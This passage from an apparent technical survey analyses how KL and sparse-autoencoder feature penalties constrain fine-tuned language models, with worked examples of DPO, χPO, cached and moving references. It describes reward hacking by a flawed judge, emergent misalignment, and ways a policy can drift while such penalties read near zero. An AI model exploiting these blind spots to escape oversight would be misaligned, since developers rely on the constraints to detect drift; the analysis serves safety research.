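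1. Run the policy over the prompt and answer, and take the hidden states at one layer.
2. Encode the hidden state at each token with the SAE.
3. Pool each feature's values over the tokens into one number, c̄ᵢ.
4. Take the k largest features of the policy and the k largest of the reference model, and let I be the union of the two sets.
5. Compare the policy's values with reference values stored before training: S(x, y) = (1/k) · Σ over i in I of ( c̄ᵢ(policy) − c̄ᵢ(reference) )²

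The penalty combines the distances for the two answers:

δ = α · ( β · S(x, y_l) − sg[ β · S(x, y_w) ] )

The operator sg holds the bracket constant during gradient computation. In training, δ therefore pulls features back toward their reference values only on rejected answers. FPO takes this form from TDPO-2, which uses the forward KL summed over tokens in place of S.

The text describes step 3 as average pooling, but the printed formula is a sum, c̄ᵢ = Σₜ cᵢₜ. Suppose a rejected answer has four tokens and k = 2. Feature A sums to 8 under the reference model and 6 under the policy, and feature B sums to 2 and 5. With sums, S = (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. With averages, S is 16 times smaller, about 0.41. For a 500-token answer, the factor is 250,000, so anyone who reimplements FPO with the published α needs to know which version produced the results.

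### Results against a KL penalty

Yin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to hold conversations, then trained them for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a dataset of ranked answers, with α = 0.5. For the 2B model, they also tested SimPO, which is similar to FPO but has no reference model, and SimPO with an added KL term. Accuracy in the table is the share of UltraFeedback pairs in which the trained model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer. Entropy measures the variety of the model's answers. The win rates come from GPT-4 Turbo's judgments on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, with TDPO-2 at 50 percent.

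| Method | Constraint | Accuracy | Entropy | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | SAE features | 64.1% | 1.68 | 51.8% | 50.2% |
| TDPO-2 | Forward KL | 64.2% | 1.68 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| SimPO + KL | KL | 63.6% | 1.66 | 50.8% | 50.6% |
| SimPO | None | 63.4% | 1.64 | 50.2% | 49.8% |

With 805 questions, the standard error of a win rate near 50 percent is about 1.8 points, so none of these win rates clearly differ. In the main comparison, FPO won 54.0 percent of the time against TDPO-2 at 2B, or 50.9 percent after the length adjustment. At 9B the two were level, at 49.9 and 50.2 percent. Yin and colleagues suggest that an SAE of the same width decomposes a smaller model more thoroughly and so constrains it more accurately.

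FPO's scores match those of a KL method, but SimPO scores nearly as well as both with no constraint. A feature penalty that had no effect would have scored almost as well, so these benchmarks can't show that FPO limits drift as a KL penalty does.

FPO used about 17 percent less GPU memory than TDPO-2, averaged over the first 1,000 steps on one H100. Part of this saving comes from storing the reference values in advance instead of keeping a second model loaded, as TDPO-2 did.

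The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of constraint. The penalty worked best near the output, so Yin and colleagues settled on layer 25, the last in Gemma-2-2B. They suspect that a penalty at an early layer does harm because the layers after it receive no gradient from it. Penalizing several layers at once reduced accuracy from 64.1 percent to 58.2 percent when they added layer 24, and to 51.4 percent, barely above chance, when they added layers 0 and 12 instead.

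### The evidence that the penalty tracks KL

Yin and colleagues made one direct comparison between the feature distance and the KL. Over 32 sets of responses, they computed the gap between the rejected and the preferred answer, once with S and once with the summed forward KL. The training methods that shrank one gap also shrank the other.

Agreement between gaps is weaker than agreement between distances, because the KL gap is zero even if the policy has moved by 100 nats on both answers. The experiments didn't test whether a small S implies a small KL on the same answer, or whether the gaps also match on text that the policy writes. The learning rate was also very low, at 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the policies compared probably hadn't moved far.

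They also offer a theorem that, if the SAE reads the final layer, the forward KL at one token is at most (M²/2) · ‖Δc‖², where Δc is the change in the features and M limits how strongly features can move the logits. The theorem assumes that the SAE reconstructs each hidden state to within a small error ε, but the proof drops that error. Two states that are each within ε of the same reconstruction can be 2ε apart with identical features. The hidden-state bound given earlier then allows a KL of up to D²ε²/2, where D is the largest distance between unembedding rows. With D = 10 and ε = 0.2, that is 2 nats at a feature distance of zero.

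The theorem also applies to all features at one token, but FPO pools over tokens and then keeps only the largest values. So the penalty fails the test for a surrogate even at the last layer.

### Changes that leave the penalty at zero

Training can change a policy's outputs through the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, which the features don't capture. Suppose the hidden state has two entries. The only active feature equals the first, and the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are ten times the second. The reference model's state is (5, 0) and the policy's is (5, 0.4). The feature equals 5 in both models, but the probability of "yes" has risen from 50 to 98 percent. In a real SAE with 50 active features and Gemma-2-2B's hidden state of 2,304 entries, the state can move in at least 2,254 independent directions without changing any active feature's value, as long as the movement is too small to switch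 another feature on.

Training can also bring a feature close to switching on without raising the penalty. Suppose it raises a feature's input from −3 to −0.1. ReLU returns zero both times, so the penalty is zero. If each unit of that input adds 2 to the log-odds of an insulting token, the odds have risen by a factor of 330, enough to raise the token's probability from 0.1 to 25 percent. A prompt that adds 0.2 to the input would also now switch the feature on in the policy, but not in the reference model, where the input would only reach −2.8.

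ReLU also causes a problem when training suppresses a feature. If the reference model has a pooled value of 5 for some feature and training switches it off throughout the answer, the penalty correctly rises. But ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative, so the penalty cannot directly switch the feature back on. This would matter most for a feature that marks dangerous requests.

Pooling hides changes in where features are active. Suppose an answer contains two verdicts, "yes" and then "no", and a feature for the coming word is active just before each one. If the policy swaps the two features, it expects "no" first and "yes" second, but the pooled values are the same, so the penalty is zero. If both models are 99 percent confident, the KL is 4.5 nats at each verdict and 9 nats in total. Changes to features outside both top-k lists also add nothing to the penalty.

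Finally, like any hidden-state distance, a penalty on SAE features does not constrain later layers. With an SAE at layer 12, a feature for "dangerous request" can keep its value of 8 while later layers stop turning it into a refusal. Placing the SAE at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, avoids most of this problem, although training can still alter the unembedding.

### How much the reconstruction error matters

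*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that an SAE with any reconstruction error may miss the features most relevant to behavior. The usual test is to replace h with ĥ inside the running model and measure how much worse it predicts text. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that this substitution, using Gemma Scope SAEs, raised the loss on 409,000 tokens of web text by 0.86 nats per token in Gemma-2-2B and by 0.89 in its chat version. In Gemma-2-2B, the probability of the correct next token therefore fell by a factor of 2.4 on average, so the features miss much of what determines that model's next token.

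The size of the error varies widely. An SAE for the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B raised the loss by only 0.06 nats. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reconstructed only about 57 percent of the variance in the hidden states. They trained their own, which reached about 90 percent.

Better SAE training narrows the gap. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a KL term to the SAE's loss for the last 25 million training tokens, a few percent of a typical run, and closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap. The same improvement would reduce a gap of 0.86 nats to between 0.43 and 0.69. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead fine-tuned the language model to work better with a fixed SAE. That can help researchers who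 study a model's features, but it would change the reference model that a penalty is supposed to preserve.

### How well an SAE fits a fine-tuned model

An SAE trained on the reference model may describe the policy less accurately as training goes on, though it often still fits well after ordinary chat training. The 0.86 and 0.89 nats above come from the same SAEs, which were trained only on the base model. Researchers have also found that SAEs transfer well from base to chat models for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The first-generation Gemma 2B is an exception. The base model's SAE raised the chat model's loss by 6.99 nats, compared with 0.06 for an SAE trained on the chat model itself, and the weights of the two models are unusually far apart.

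In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) tracked the features during training. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model, each on a different task, and compared each copy with the original on held-out examples. The table gives the average cosine similarity, using an SAE of 262,144 features. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

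| Training task | Hidden states, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls (50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the high similarity of the hidden states hides substantial rewriting. This would favor a feature penalty over a plain distance, since features capture more of the change. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28 percent of their length, so the hidden states are less similar than the cosine suggests. Features also switch on and off at a threshold, so a small, harmless shift can change them abruptly. Chopra didn't compare either measure with the change in output probabilities,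 which would show which better tracks drift.

Fine-tuning an image model can leave an SAE unable to reconstruct the model's activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on CLIP's image encoder and then fine-tuned the encoder to classify photographs. The share of variance that the SAE failed to explain rose from 22 to 128 percent, so its reconstructions were worse than always predicting zero. Only 19 percent of the original features remained in use. With a squared-distance penalty on the final representation, the unexplained share was 23 percent, although a third of the features still changed.

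For a feature penalty, a collapse like this means the policy has moved mostly in directions the SAE can't represent. As the drift grows, the penalty then measures a smaller share of it.

### Repairs to the feature penalty

Morelli and colleagues address the reconstruction error directly. Their method, SAE-FT, adds a penalty on any movement that the SAE can't express,

‖ Δh − W_dec Δc ‖²

where Δh is the change in the representation, Δc the change in its features, and W_dec the matrix that turns features back into a representation. A second term penalizes features that were off in the original model, but existing features can grow or shrink freely. After training, the unexplained share of variance was 25 percent and 78 percent of the features remained in use.

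SAE-FT improved only slightly on simpler penalties. Its average accuracy on four shifted versions of the ImageNet photograph collection was 64.6 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for a plain squared distance. Its advantage was larger on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar locations, where it scored 38.1 and the plain distance scored 34.7, though its results there varied by 1.6 points between runs.

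Ning and colleagues deal with the problems of inactive features and swapped positions. They train a language model on a series of tasks and try to preserve its earlier skills. After each task they store the hidden states for 200 training sequences. During later tasks they penalize the policy wherever it violates

| zᵢ(policy) − zᵢ(stored) | ≤ κσᵢ

Here zᵢ is the input to feature i before the threshold, σᵢ is its standard deviation on the stored text, and κ = 1. The limit applies separately at each token, to both active and inactive features. Ning and colleagues set a limit for each feature because a limit on the average would let a few features drift far.

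Over a sequence of eight tasks scored from 0 to 1, Gemma-2 9B lost an average of 0.012 points per task with this penalty, compared with 0.185 without protection. Its final average score was 0.559 with the penalty and 0.379 without protection. These scores cover only the protected tasks, so they don't show how far the model's other outputs moved.

The repair also loses most of the sparsity. The SAE has 16,384 features and the hidden state only 3,584 entries, so matching every zᵢ exactly would normally fix the whole hidden state. The penalty is then a weighted distance between hidden states, with a tolerance of one standard deviation per feature. Every feature can move that far at every token without being penalized, so a penalty of zero still allows drift. Ning and colleagues also cap the penalty at half the task loss and apply it at layer 31 of 42, which leaves ten later layers unconstrained.

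### Selective control of named behaviors

The best argument for features is that a developer can choose which ones to protect. Ning and colleagues tested whether features allow a cleaner choice than the model's own neurons or weights. A linear classifier distinguished task-relevant SAE features from the others fairly well, scoring 0.87 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. On ordinary neurons it scored 0.50. Protecting one task's weights constrained other tasks' features 91 to 96 percent as strongly as its own. Protecting SAE features instead lowered this to 43 to 61 percent.

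Yin and colleagues tried selective control with FPO. For each behavior, they picked the 50 features that responded most to it, checked them on whole datasets, and trained Gemma-2-2B with and without the penalty on those features.

| Penalized features | Behavior measured | Penalty off | Penalty on |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON formatting | Correct JSON when requested | 46% | 4% |
| French | Answers in French | 80% | 3% |
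| Safety | Successful attacks | 30% | 80% |
| Harmful content | Successful attacks | 30% | 5% |
| Positive sentiment | Positive answers | 65% | 5% |
| Negative sentiment | Positive answers | 65% | 93% |

The effects are large and partly selective. With the JSON feature penalized, the model still capitalized text correctly 73 percent of the time and highlighted it correctly 55 percent. With the French features penalized, it still answered in German 45 percent of the time and in Italian 50 percent.

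However, the policy doesn't appear to have stayed close to the reference model in the sentiment runs. The reference model has only one rate of positive answers, which can't be close to both 5 and 93 percent, so the policy ended at least 44 points away from it in at least one of the two runs. By the same reasoning, at least one of the safety runs ended 37 points or more away. Holding some features near their reference values apparently shifted the training pressure to others. A developer who wants to preserve a behavior would have to measure the behavior as well as the feature.

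Training through features can also damage abilities it doesn't target. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two Gemma-2 chat models and trained a small adapter to adjust the SAE features at one layer to fit human preferences. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the adapter fitted the preferences better than full fine-tuning did, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 76 percent to zero, compared with 78 percent after full fine-tuning. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the SAE's features mix what the preferences reward with what mathematics requires. The adapter relied mainly on features for style and formatting. Disabling its changes to those features raised the training loss from 2.46 to 3.21, while disabling its changes to features for concepts such as honesty and safety raised it only to 2.67.

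*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) removes chosen directions instead of penalizing them. Researchers first look for unwanted concepts in the hidden states, using either an SAE or principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. This requires only the training data or the model's answers to generic prompts, not examples of the unwanted behavior. During fine-tuning, CAFT deletes the part of each hidden state that lies along those directions, so the model has to learn the task without them.

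In tests on the insecure-code version of emergent misalignment, CAFT with directions from principal component analysis made misaligned answers 18 times rarer in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6 times rarer in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both models could still write insecure code, which the training data was meant to teach. SAE directions also helped, but less. They did better on multiple-choice tasks in which every training example contained a misleading cue. On test questions where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy sometimes rose from near zero to near 100 percent. Directions that people chose by interpreting them worked better than random directions or the strongest ones.

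CAFT's developers caution that the deleted subspaces may be "leaky", meaning the model could learn the same concept through the remaining directions. It could also learn another bad generalization that nobody thought to delete. For emergent misalignment, they expect examples of good behavior to work better, and they recommend CAFT when such examples aren't available.

### Matching features of generated text

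All of these methods compare how two models process the same text. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, compare the texts that a model writes. A frozen copy of the starting model reads both the policy's completions and the correct ones, and its hidden states at three depths serve as features, with no SAE. The main term of the loss is

‖ average features of the policy's completions − average features of the correct completions ‖²

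Because the feature network is frozen, the policy can lower this loss only by writing different text, not by changing its own later layers or moving activity into a reconstruction error. But different sets of answers can have the same average. A model whose answers are half blunt and half effusive may have the same average tone as one whose answers are all neutral.

A KL term can resolve this ambiguity because it favors the policy closest to the reference model among those that fit the averages equally well. Jelassi and colleagues analyze this combination and show that the best policy is the reference distribution multiplied by an exponential function of the features, much like the optimal policy under a reward and a KL penalty.

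The experiments left out the KL term, though, and combined feature matching with ordinary next-token training. In tests on code and translation, this combination was as accurate as RL with verifiable rewards and predicted held-out text better. But the aim was to match correct answers, and a policy can do that while moving away from the reference model on prompts outside the training set.

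## Cached and moving references

FPO can store its reference values before training because a frozen model gives the same output whenever it reads the same text. Any other penalty on fixed texts can also use stored values. The code can then compare the policy with the reference only at the cached prefixes. Other methods let the reference change as the policy trains, so the comparison covers only part of the policy's drift since training began.

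### What to store

DPO needs the least storage, at one reference log-probability per answer. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), this term makes the KL constraint implicit in the loss. But the log-probability is a sum over tokens, so changes at different positions can cancel. Suppose the reference model gives an answer's first token a probability of 0.5 and its last token 0.05. If the policy swaps these values, the answer's log-probability stays the same, but the policy now starts with a different token 95 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

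Storing the top-k values at each position gives part of the distribution, and determines the rest only if k exceeds the width of the hidden state, as explained earlier. Storing the final hidden state g loses nothing at that position. The code saves g after the last normalization step and later rebuilds every logit as

z = U g + b

where U is the reference model's frozen unembedding and b is a bias vector, if the model has one. From z, the code can compute the exact next-token KL in either direction, or a top-k divergence for any k.

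The table uses the sizes that Khanbayov and Kurban give for Qwen3-8B with 16-bit values, and applies them to 100,000 answers of 500 tokens.

| Stored reference value | Size | Total for 50 million positions |
|---|---|---|
| One log-probability per answer | 4 bytes per answer | 0.4 megabytes |
| Top 256 tokens | 1,536 bytes per position | 77 gigabytes |
| Final hidden state | 8,192 bytes per position | 410 gigabytes |
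| All logits | 303,872 bytes per position | 15.2 terabytes |

Rebuilding the logits takes about 1.2 billion operations per position. If training changes the policy's unembedding, the code must also keep a frozen copy of U, which takes up 1.2 gigabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the whole model.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested hidden-state caching by training Qwen3-0.6B to imitate Qwen3-8B for 200 steps. At every step they computed the loss with both the live teacher and its stored 16-bit hidden states, and the results were identical. Compressing the states to 8 bits introduced an error nearly seven orders of magnitude larger on a real model than on a synthetic one, so a developer who wants a smaller cache should test the compression on the real model. They report that DeepSeek already uses hidden-state caches in distillation.

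### Prefixes that the stored text lacks

Even an exact cache covers only the prefixes in the stored text, but in use the model has to continue text it generated itself, as *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) points out.

Suppose the reference model gives some first token a probability of one in a million, and no stored answer begins with it. Training raises this probability to 1 percent. After that token, the policy's text diverges from the reference model by a total of 1,000 nats. The two models otherwise agree, apart from the small loss of probability at the first position. The reverse KL is

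0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999999) + 0.01 · 1,000 = 0.082 + 10 = 10.08 nats

With stored hidden states, the code computes the KL divergence at the first position exactly, as 0.082 nats, but it has no reference values for the continuation. The penalty therefore stays at 0.082 nats no matter how far the continuation diverges from the reference model.

The forward KL gives the continuation almost no weight, because the reference model would write it only once in a million answers. The forward KL is 0.010 nats at the first position, and the continuation adds 0.001 if the forward divergence along it is also 1,000 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total of 0.011 nats still limits the change in any event's probability to 7 percentage points, and the actual change is 1 point. A cache of the reference model's answers gives the right forward KL on average, but it almost never includes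 the continuation, so it can't be used to measure what the policy does in the 1 percent of answers where it writes that continuation.

Small departures also add up over an answer. If the policy has a 0.1 percent chance at each of 500 positions of choosing a token the reference model almost never chooses, about 39 percent of its answers contain such a token. The forward KL is about 0.5 nats per answer, or 0.001 per token. The stored text contains almost no examples of what follows such a token.

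If people or another model wrote the stored answers, the average over those answers is neither the forward nor the reverse KL, so even the 7-point limit no longer applies.

Importance weights can't restore the missing prefixes. *Lightning OPD* (2026) trains a student on answers that its initial version wrote, using stored teacher log-probabilities, and sets every importance weight to 1. In the example above, an answer that begins with the rare token would need a weight of about 10,000 for that token alone, but the dataset contains no such answer.

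The practical effect of missing prefixes depends on how far the policy moves. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes errors that compound once a student continues its own text instead of a teacher's. But in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training on cached answers did about as well as online training when the cache held more of the teacher's distribution. Students trained with one teacher value per token, as in Lightning OPD, consistently scored below their starting model. When the same cached answers came with probabilities for several candidate tokens at selected positions, students beat the starting model on all five benchmarks with both teachers. In these runs, the coarse stored values did more harm than the fixed prefixes. However, the benchmarks measured task performance, which a rare new behavior would hardly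 affect.

### DPO and answers outside the dataset

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. If both answers' probabilities fall by the same factor, the loss doesn't change, and the probability they lose goes to other answers. In the table, policies A and B have the same DPO loss.

| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
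| Preferred answer | 45% | 81% | 9% |
| Rejected answer | 45% | 9% | 1% |
| Answer outside the dataset | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Difference in log-ratios | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.33 nats | 1.79 nats |

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that the reverse KL can be infinite even when DPO fits its data almost perfectly. In their construction, the reference model gives only two answers. The policy assigns each slightly too little probability and puts the remainder on a third answer, which the reference never gives. They conclude that DPO needs *global coverage*, meaning that no policy may give any answer more than a fixed constant C times its reference probability.

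A language model technically meets this condition, because softmax never gives a token zero probability, but C can be enormous. If the reference model gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability of 0.5, a policy that always produces that answer has raised the answer's probability by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰.

Song and colleagues show that RL with a KL penalty needs less coverage because it computes the penalty on the policy's own answers. A bounded reward then keeps the optimal policy's reverse KL finite, though the bound is weak.

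DPO can put probability in the wrong places outside its dataset. Song and colleagues simulated a choice among 500 answers with unrelated rewards, and the training pairs covered only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although it had no information about their quality. In a second simulation, the answers shared features, so the training pairs carried information about the unseen answers. DPO raised the probability of the best answer, which was not in the dataset, and lowered the probability of the preferred answers in the dataset. Moving probability outside the dataset can therefore improve a policy, but we can't tell from the DPO loss alone whether it has.

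More data helps only if it covers what the policy might do. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) questions whether a fixed dataset can provide enough coverage for the strongest models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) argues for collecting new answers during training for the same reason.

Song and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a reverse-KL penalty on answers that the policy generates during training. The penalty has the same gradient as k1 in the reward. It needs no new preference labels, but it needs the reference model's probabilities for these new answers, so caching can't replace the reference model.

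In tests on summarizing Reddit posts, HyPO lowered the reverse KL from 44.9 to 27.1 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 69.0 to 49.0 nats for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. GPT-4 preferred the smaller model's summaries 46.4 percent of the time, up from 42.2 percent, and the larger model's 50.5 percent of the time, up from 44.4 percent. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so even with the online penalty, the reverse KL averaged more than half a nat per token.

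### A divergence that penalizes large ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is itself too weak for training on fixed preference data. They add the χ² divergence,

D(policy ‖ reference) = ½ Σ reference(y) · ( policy(y)/reference(y) − 1 )²

which grows with the square of the probability ratio. The KL is at most 2D, so a known value of D passes the earlier test for a surrogate. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log z for the ratio z between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, χPO uses z + log z.

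With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β). With the χ² term, the limit is of the order of 1 + R/β. In the toy case from earlier, where a flawed judge gives bad outputs one more point of reward, the optimal shares of bad outputs are:

| Penalty weight β | KL, reference rate 1% | KL plus χ², reference rate 1% | KL, one in a million | KL plus χ², one in a million |
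|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 2.2% | 0.0007% | 0.0002% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4.4% | 0.015% | 0.0004% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.0009% |

These figures describe the optimum over all possible answers, but χPO trains only on stored pairs. In the three-answer example, policy A has a lower χPO loss than policy B, but a policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 9, 0.2 and 90.8 percent has the same loss as A. The proof by Huang and colleagues assumes that the reference model generated the stored answers, so an answer with a 10 percent probability would normally be among them. It also assumes that probability ratios are bounded for every policy that training could reach, which an ordinary network doesn't satisfy automatically.

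Under these assumptions, the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the reference model covers the one policy χPO has to match (*single-policy coverage*), while the amount DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy that training could reach.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summary to a baseline.

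| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods performed about equally with standard settings (first row). χPO did much better when the penalty was weak or training was long, and its policies also had a much lower KL from the reference model at the same β. This was a preliminary test of one small model on one task.

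Later theory partly answers the claim that KL regularization is too weak. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a KL penalty is enough under single-policy coverage if the algorithm also uses pessimism, which lowers its reward estimates where data is scarce. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends this result to forward KL. It also notes that, without pessimism, the known guarantees for reverse KL need either coverage of all policies or a sample size that can grow exponentially in 1/β.

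These results include the KL penalty in the objective, whereas Huang and colleagues measure reward alone, so the two claims are compatible. The later results also concern simplified problems in which each answer is a single choice, and they require pessimism that neither DPO nor ordinary RLHF code includes.

### References that move

A fixed reference eventually slows training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term can come to dominate the loss, which shrinks the updates. Its solution is to replace the reference model periodically with a recent copy of the policy and restart the optimizer. *EMA Policy Gradient* instead uses a running average. At regular intervals, its algorithm sets

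reference weights ← η · reference weights + (1 − η) · policy weights

where η, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the reference follows the policy.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, apply both kinds of update to offline preference training and call the results trust-region methods. They argue that DPO's loss flattens as the gap between preferred and rejected answers grows. If the probabilities of both answers have started to fall by then, the fall is hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference returns the gap to zero and restores the curvature. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the dataset, and both versions with a moving reference reduced this effect.

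They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, after supervised fine-tuning, with DPO and two related losses, IPO and KTO. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Fixed reference | Running average | Periodic reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

The running average gave the current policy a weight of 0.8 at every step, and the resets came every 32 steps. In an earlier test on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the same weight of 0.8 won 19 percent of comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 75 percent, while a weight of 0.6 won 46 percent and lost 42 percent.

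These references stay very close to the policy. If the policy's weights move by the same amount at each step, a running average that gives the current policy a weight of 0.6 trails it by two thirds of a step. After ten steps, the original model's share of the average is 0.01 percent.

Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that their policies end further from the original model, but they consider this harmless if quality improves. At the same KL from the original model, their methods scored higher on helpfulness, harmlessness and similar ratings. GPT-4 models gave all these scores, and ratings of typical answers are weak evidence about rare behaviors.

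Moving the reference also cancels much of the compute saving from caching, because the code has to recompute every stored reference value after each reset. A running-average reference changes too often for caching to help.

### Small steps and accumulated drift

With a moving reference, a small KL before each reset doesn't bound the KL from the original policy. The KL between two unit-variance Gaussian distributions is half the squared distance between their means. If the policy's mean moves by 1 before each reset, the KL is 0.5 nats each time. After 20 resets in the same direction, the mean has moved by 20 and the KL from the original is 200 nats, although the 20 separate KLs add up to only 10 nats.

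A running-average reference hides the drift in the same way. If the policy's mean moves by 0.1 per update and the average has η = 0.9, the average settles 0.9 behind the policy, and the KL to the reference levels off at 0.4 nats. After 200 updates, the KL from the original is again 200 nats.

A reward tends to push the policy in the same direction every round, so the steps add up, whereas random steps would partly cancel. In each round of training with resets, the optimal policy is the previous policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. After n rounds, the result is the original model multiplied by exp(nr/β) and rescaled, which is the optimum for a fixed reference with a penalty of β/n. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns of the same accumulation in diffusion models.

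The table shows how resetting the reference affects a bad behavior in the toy case. It assumes β = 0.5, a reset after every round, and training that reaches its optimum each time.

| Round | Bad outputs | KL from the previous policy | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | | |
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |
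| 5 | 99.6% | 0.02 | 4.56 |

The KL from the previous policy is smallest in the last round, when almost every output is bad.

Total variation is easier to control because the distance across several steps is never more than the sum of the distances for each step. To guarantee that no event's probability changes by more than 10 percentage points over 20 resets, a developer could limit each step to half a point. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of at most 0.00005 nats per step is enough to ensure this.

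Resets may still be better than weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a fixed reference whose penalty fell to β/i in round i. The two methods have the same optimum. The falling penalty did better than a constant one, but resets did better than both. The paper's suggested explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model was accurate in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty toward the original model doesn't.

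*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives another reason to use a moving target. If each round's policy stays close enough in KL to that round's optimum, training converges and the best answers keep enough probability for the policy to find them. This protects exploration but doesn't keep the policy near the original model.

A developer who uses a moving reference can still track total drift by keeping the original weights on disk and occasionally running them on the policy's new answers. Checking against stored hidden states for a fixed set of the original model's answers takes less compute, but it misses the prefixes described above.

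### Losses without a reference

Some preference losses use no reference model, so they avoid the memory to hold it, the forward pass through it and the cache of its log-probabilities. SimPO trains the model so that the preferred answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed margin. ORPO takes the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer and adds a term that compares the odds of the two answers.

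These losses depend only on the current policy's probabilities for the stored answers. Two policies that assign those answers the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one is the starting model and the other has changed completely on every other prompt. ORPO's supervised term raises the probability of the dataset's preferred answers, which the starting model may never have given.

The starting weights, a low learning rate and short training can keep the policy close to the reference model. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that on-policy RL also tends to stay near its starting point, but SimPO and ORPO normally train on fixed answers. In the FPO experiments, SimPO's benchmark scores were close to those of the constrained methods, which shows that a policy can perform well without being constrained to a reference model. To learn how far the policy has moved, a developer has to bring back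 the reference model and measure the divergence separately.

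## Prompts and decoding settings the penalty did not cover

Even an exact KL penalty measures a policy's divergence from its reference model only on the prompts chosen for it. A penalty computed on mathematics problems does not limit how far the policy's answers to medical questions can drift. It also compares the models' current probabilities, so it does not cover a deployed system that always picks the most likely token, or changes from later training.

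### The guarantee on new prompts

Let K(x) be the exact reverse KL over whole answers to prompt x. Let T(x) be the prompt's share of the training prompts and U(x) its share of the prompts in use. Training penalizes the average Σ T(x)·K(x), but drift in use depends on Σ U(x)·K(x). If all the training prompts are mathematics problems, a policy that matches the reference model on every mathematics problem but never refuses any other request has a training average of zero.

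A bound returns if no prompt is more than C times as common in use as in training, which is a cap on the *density ratio* U(x)/T(x). Then

Σ U(x) · K(x) ≤ C · Σ T(x) · K(x)

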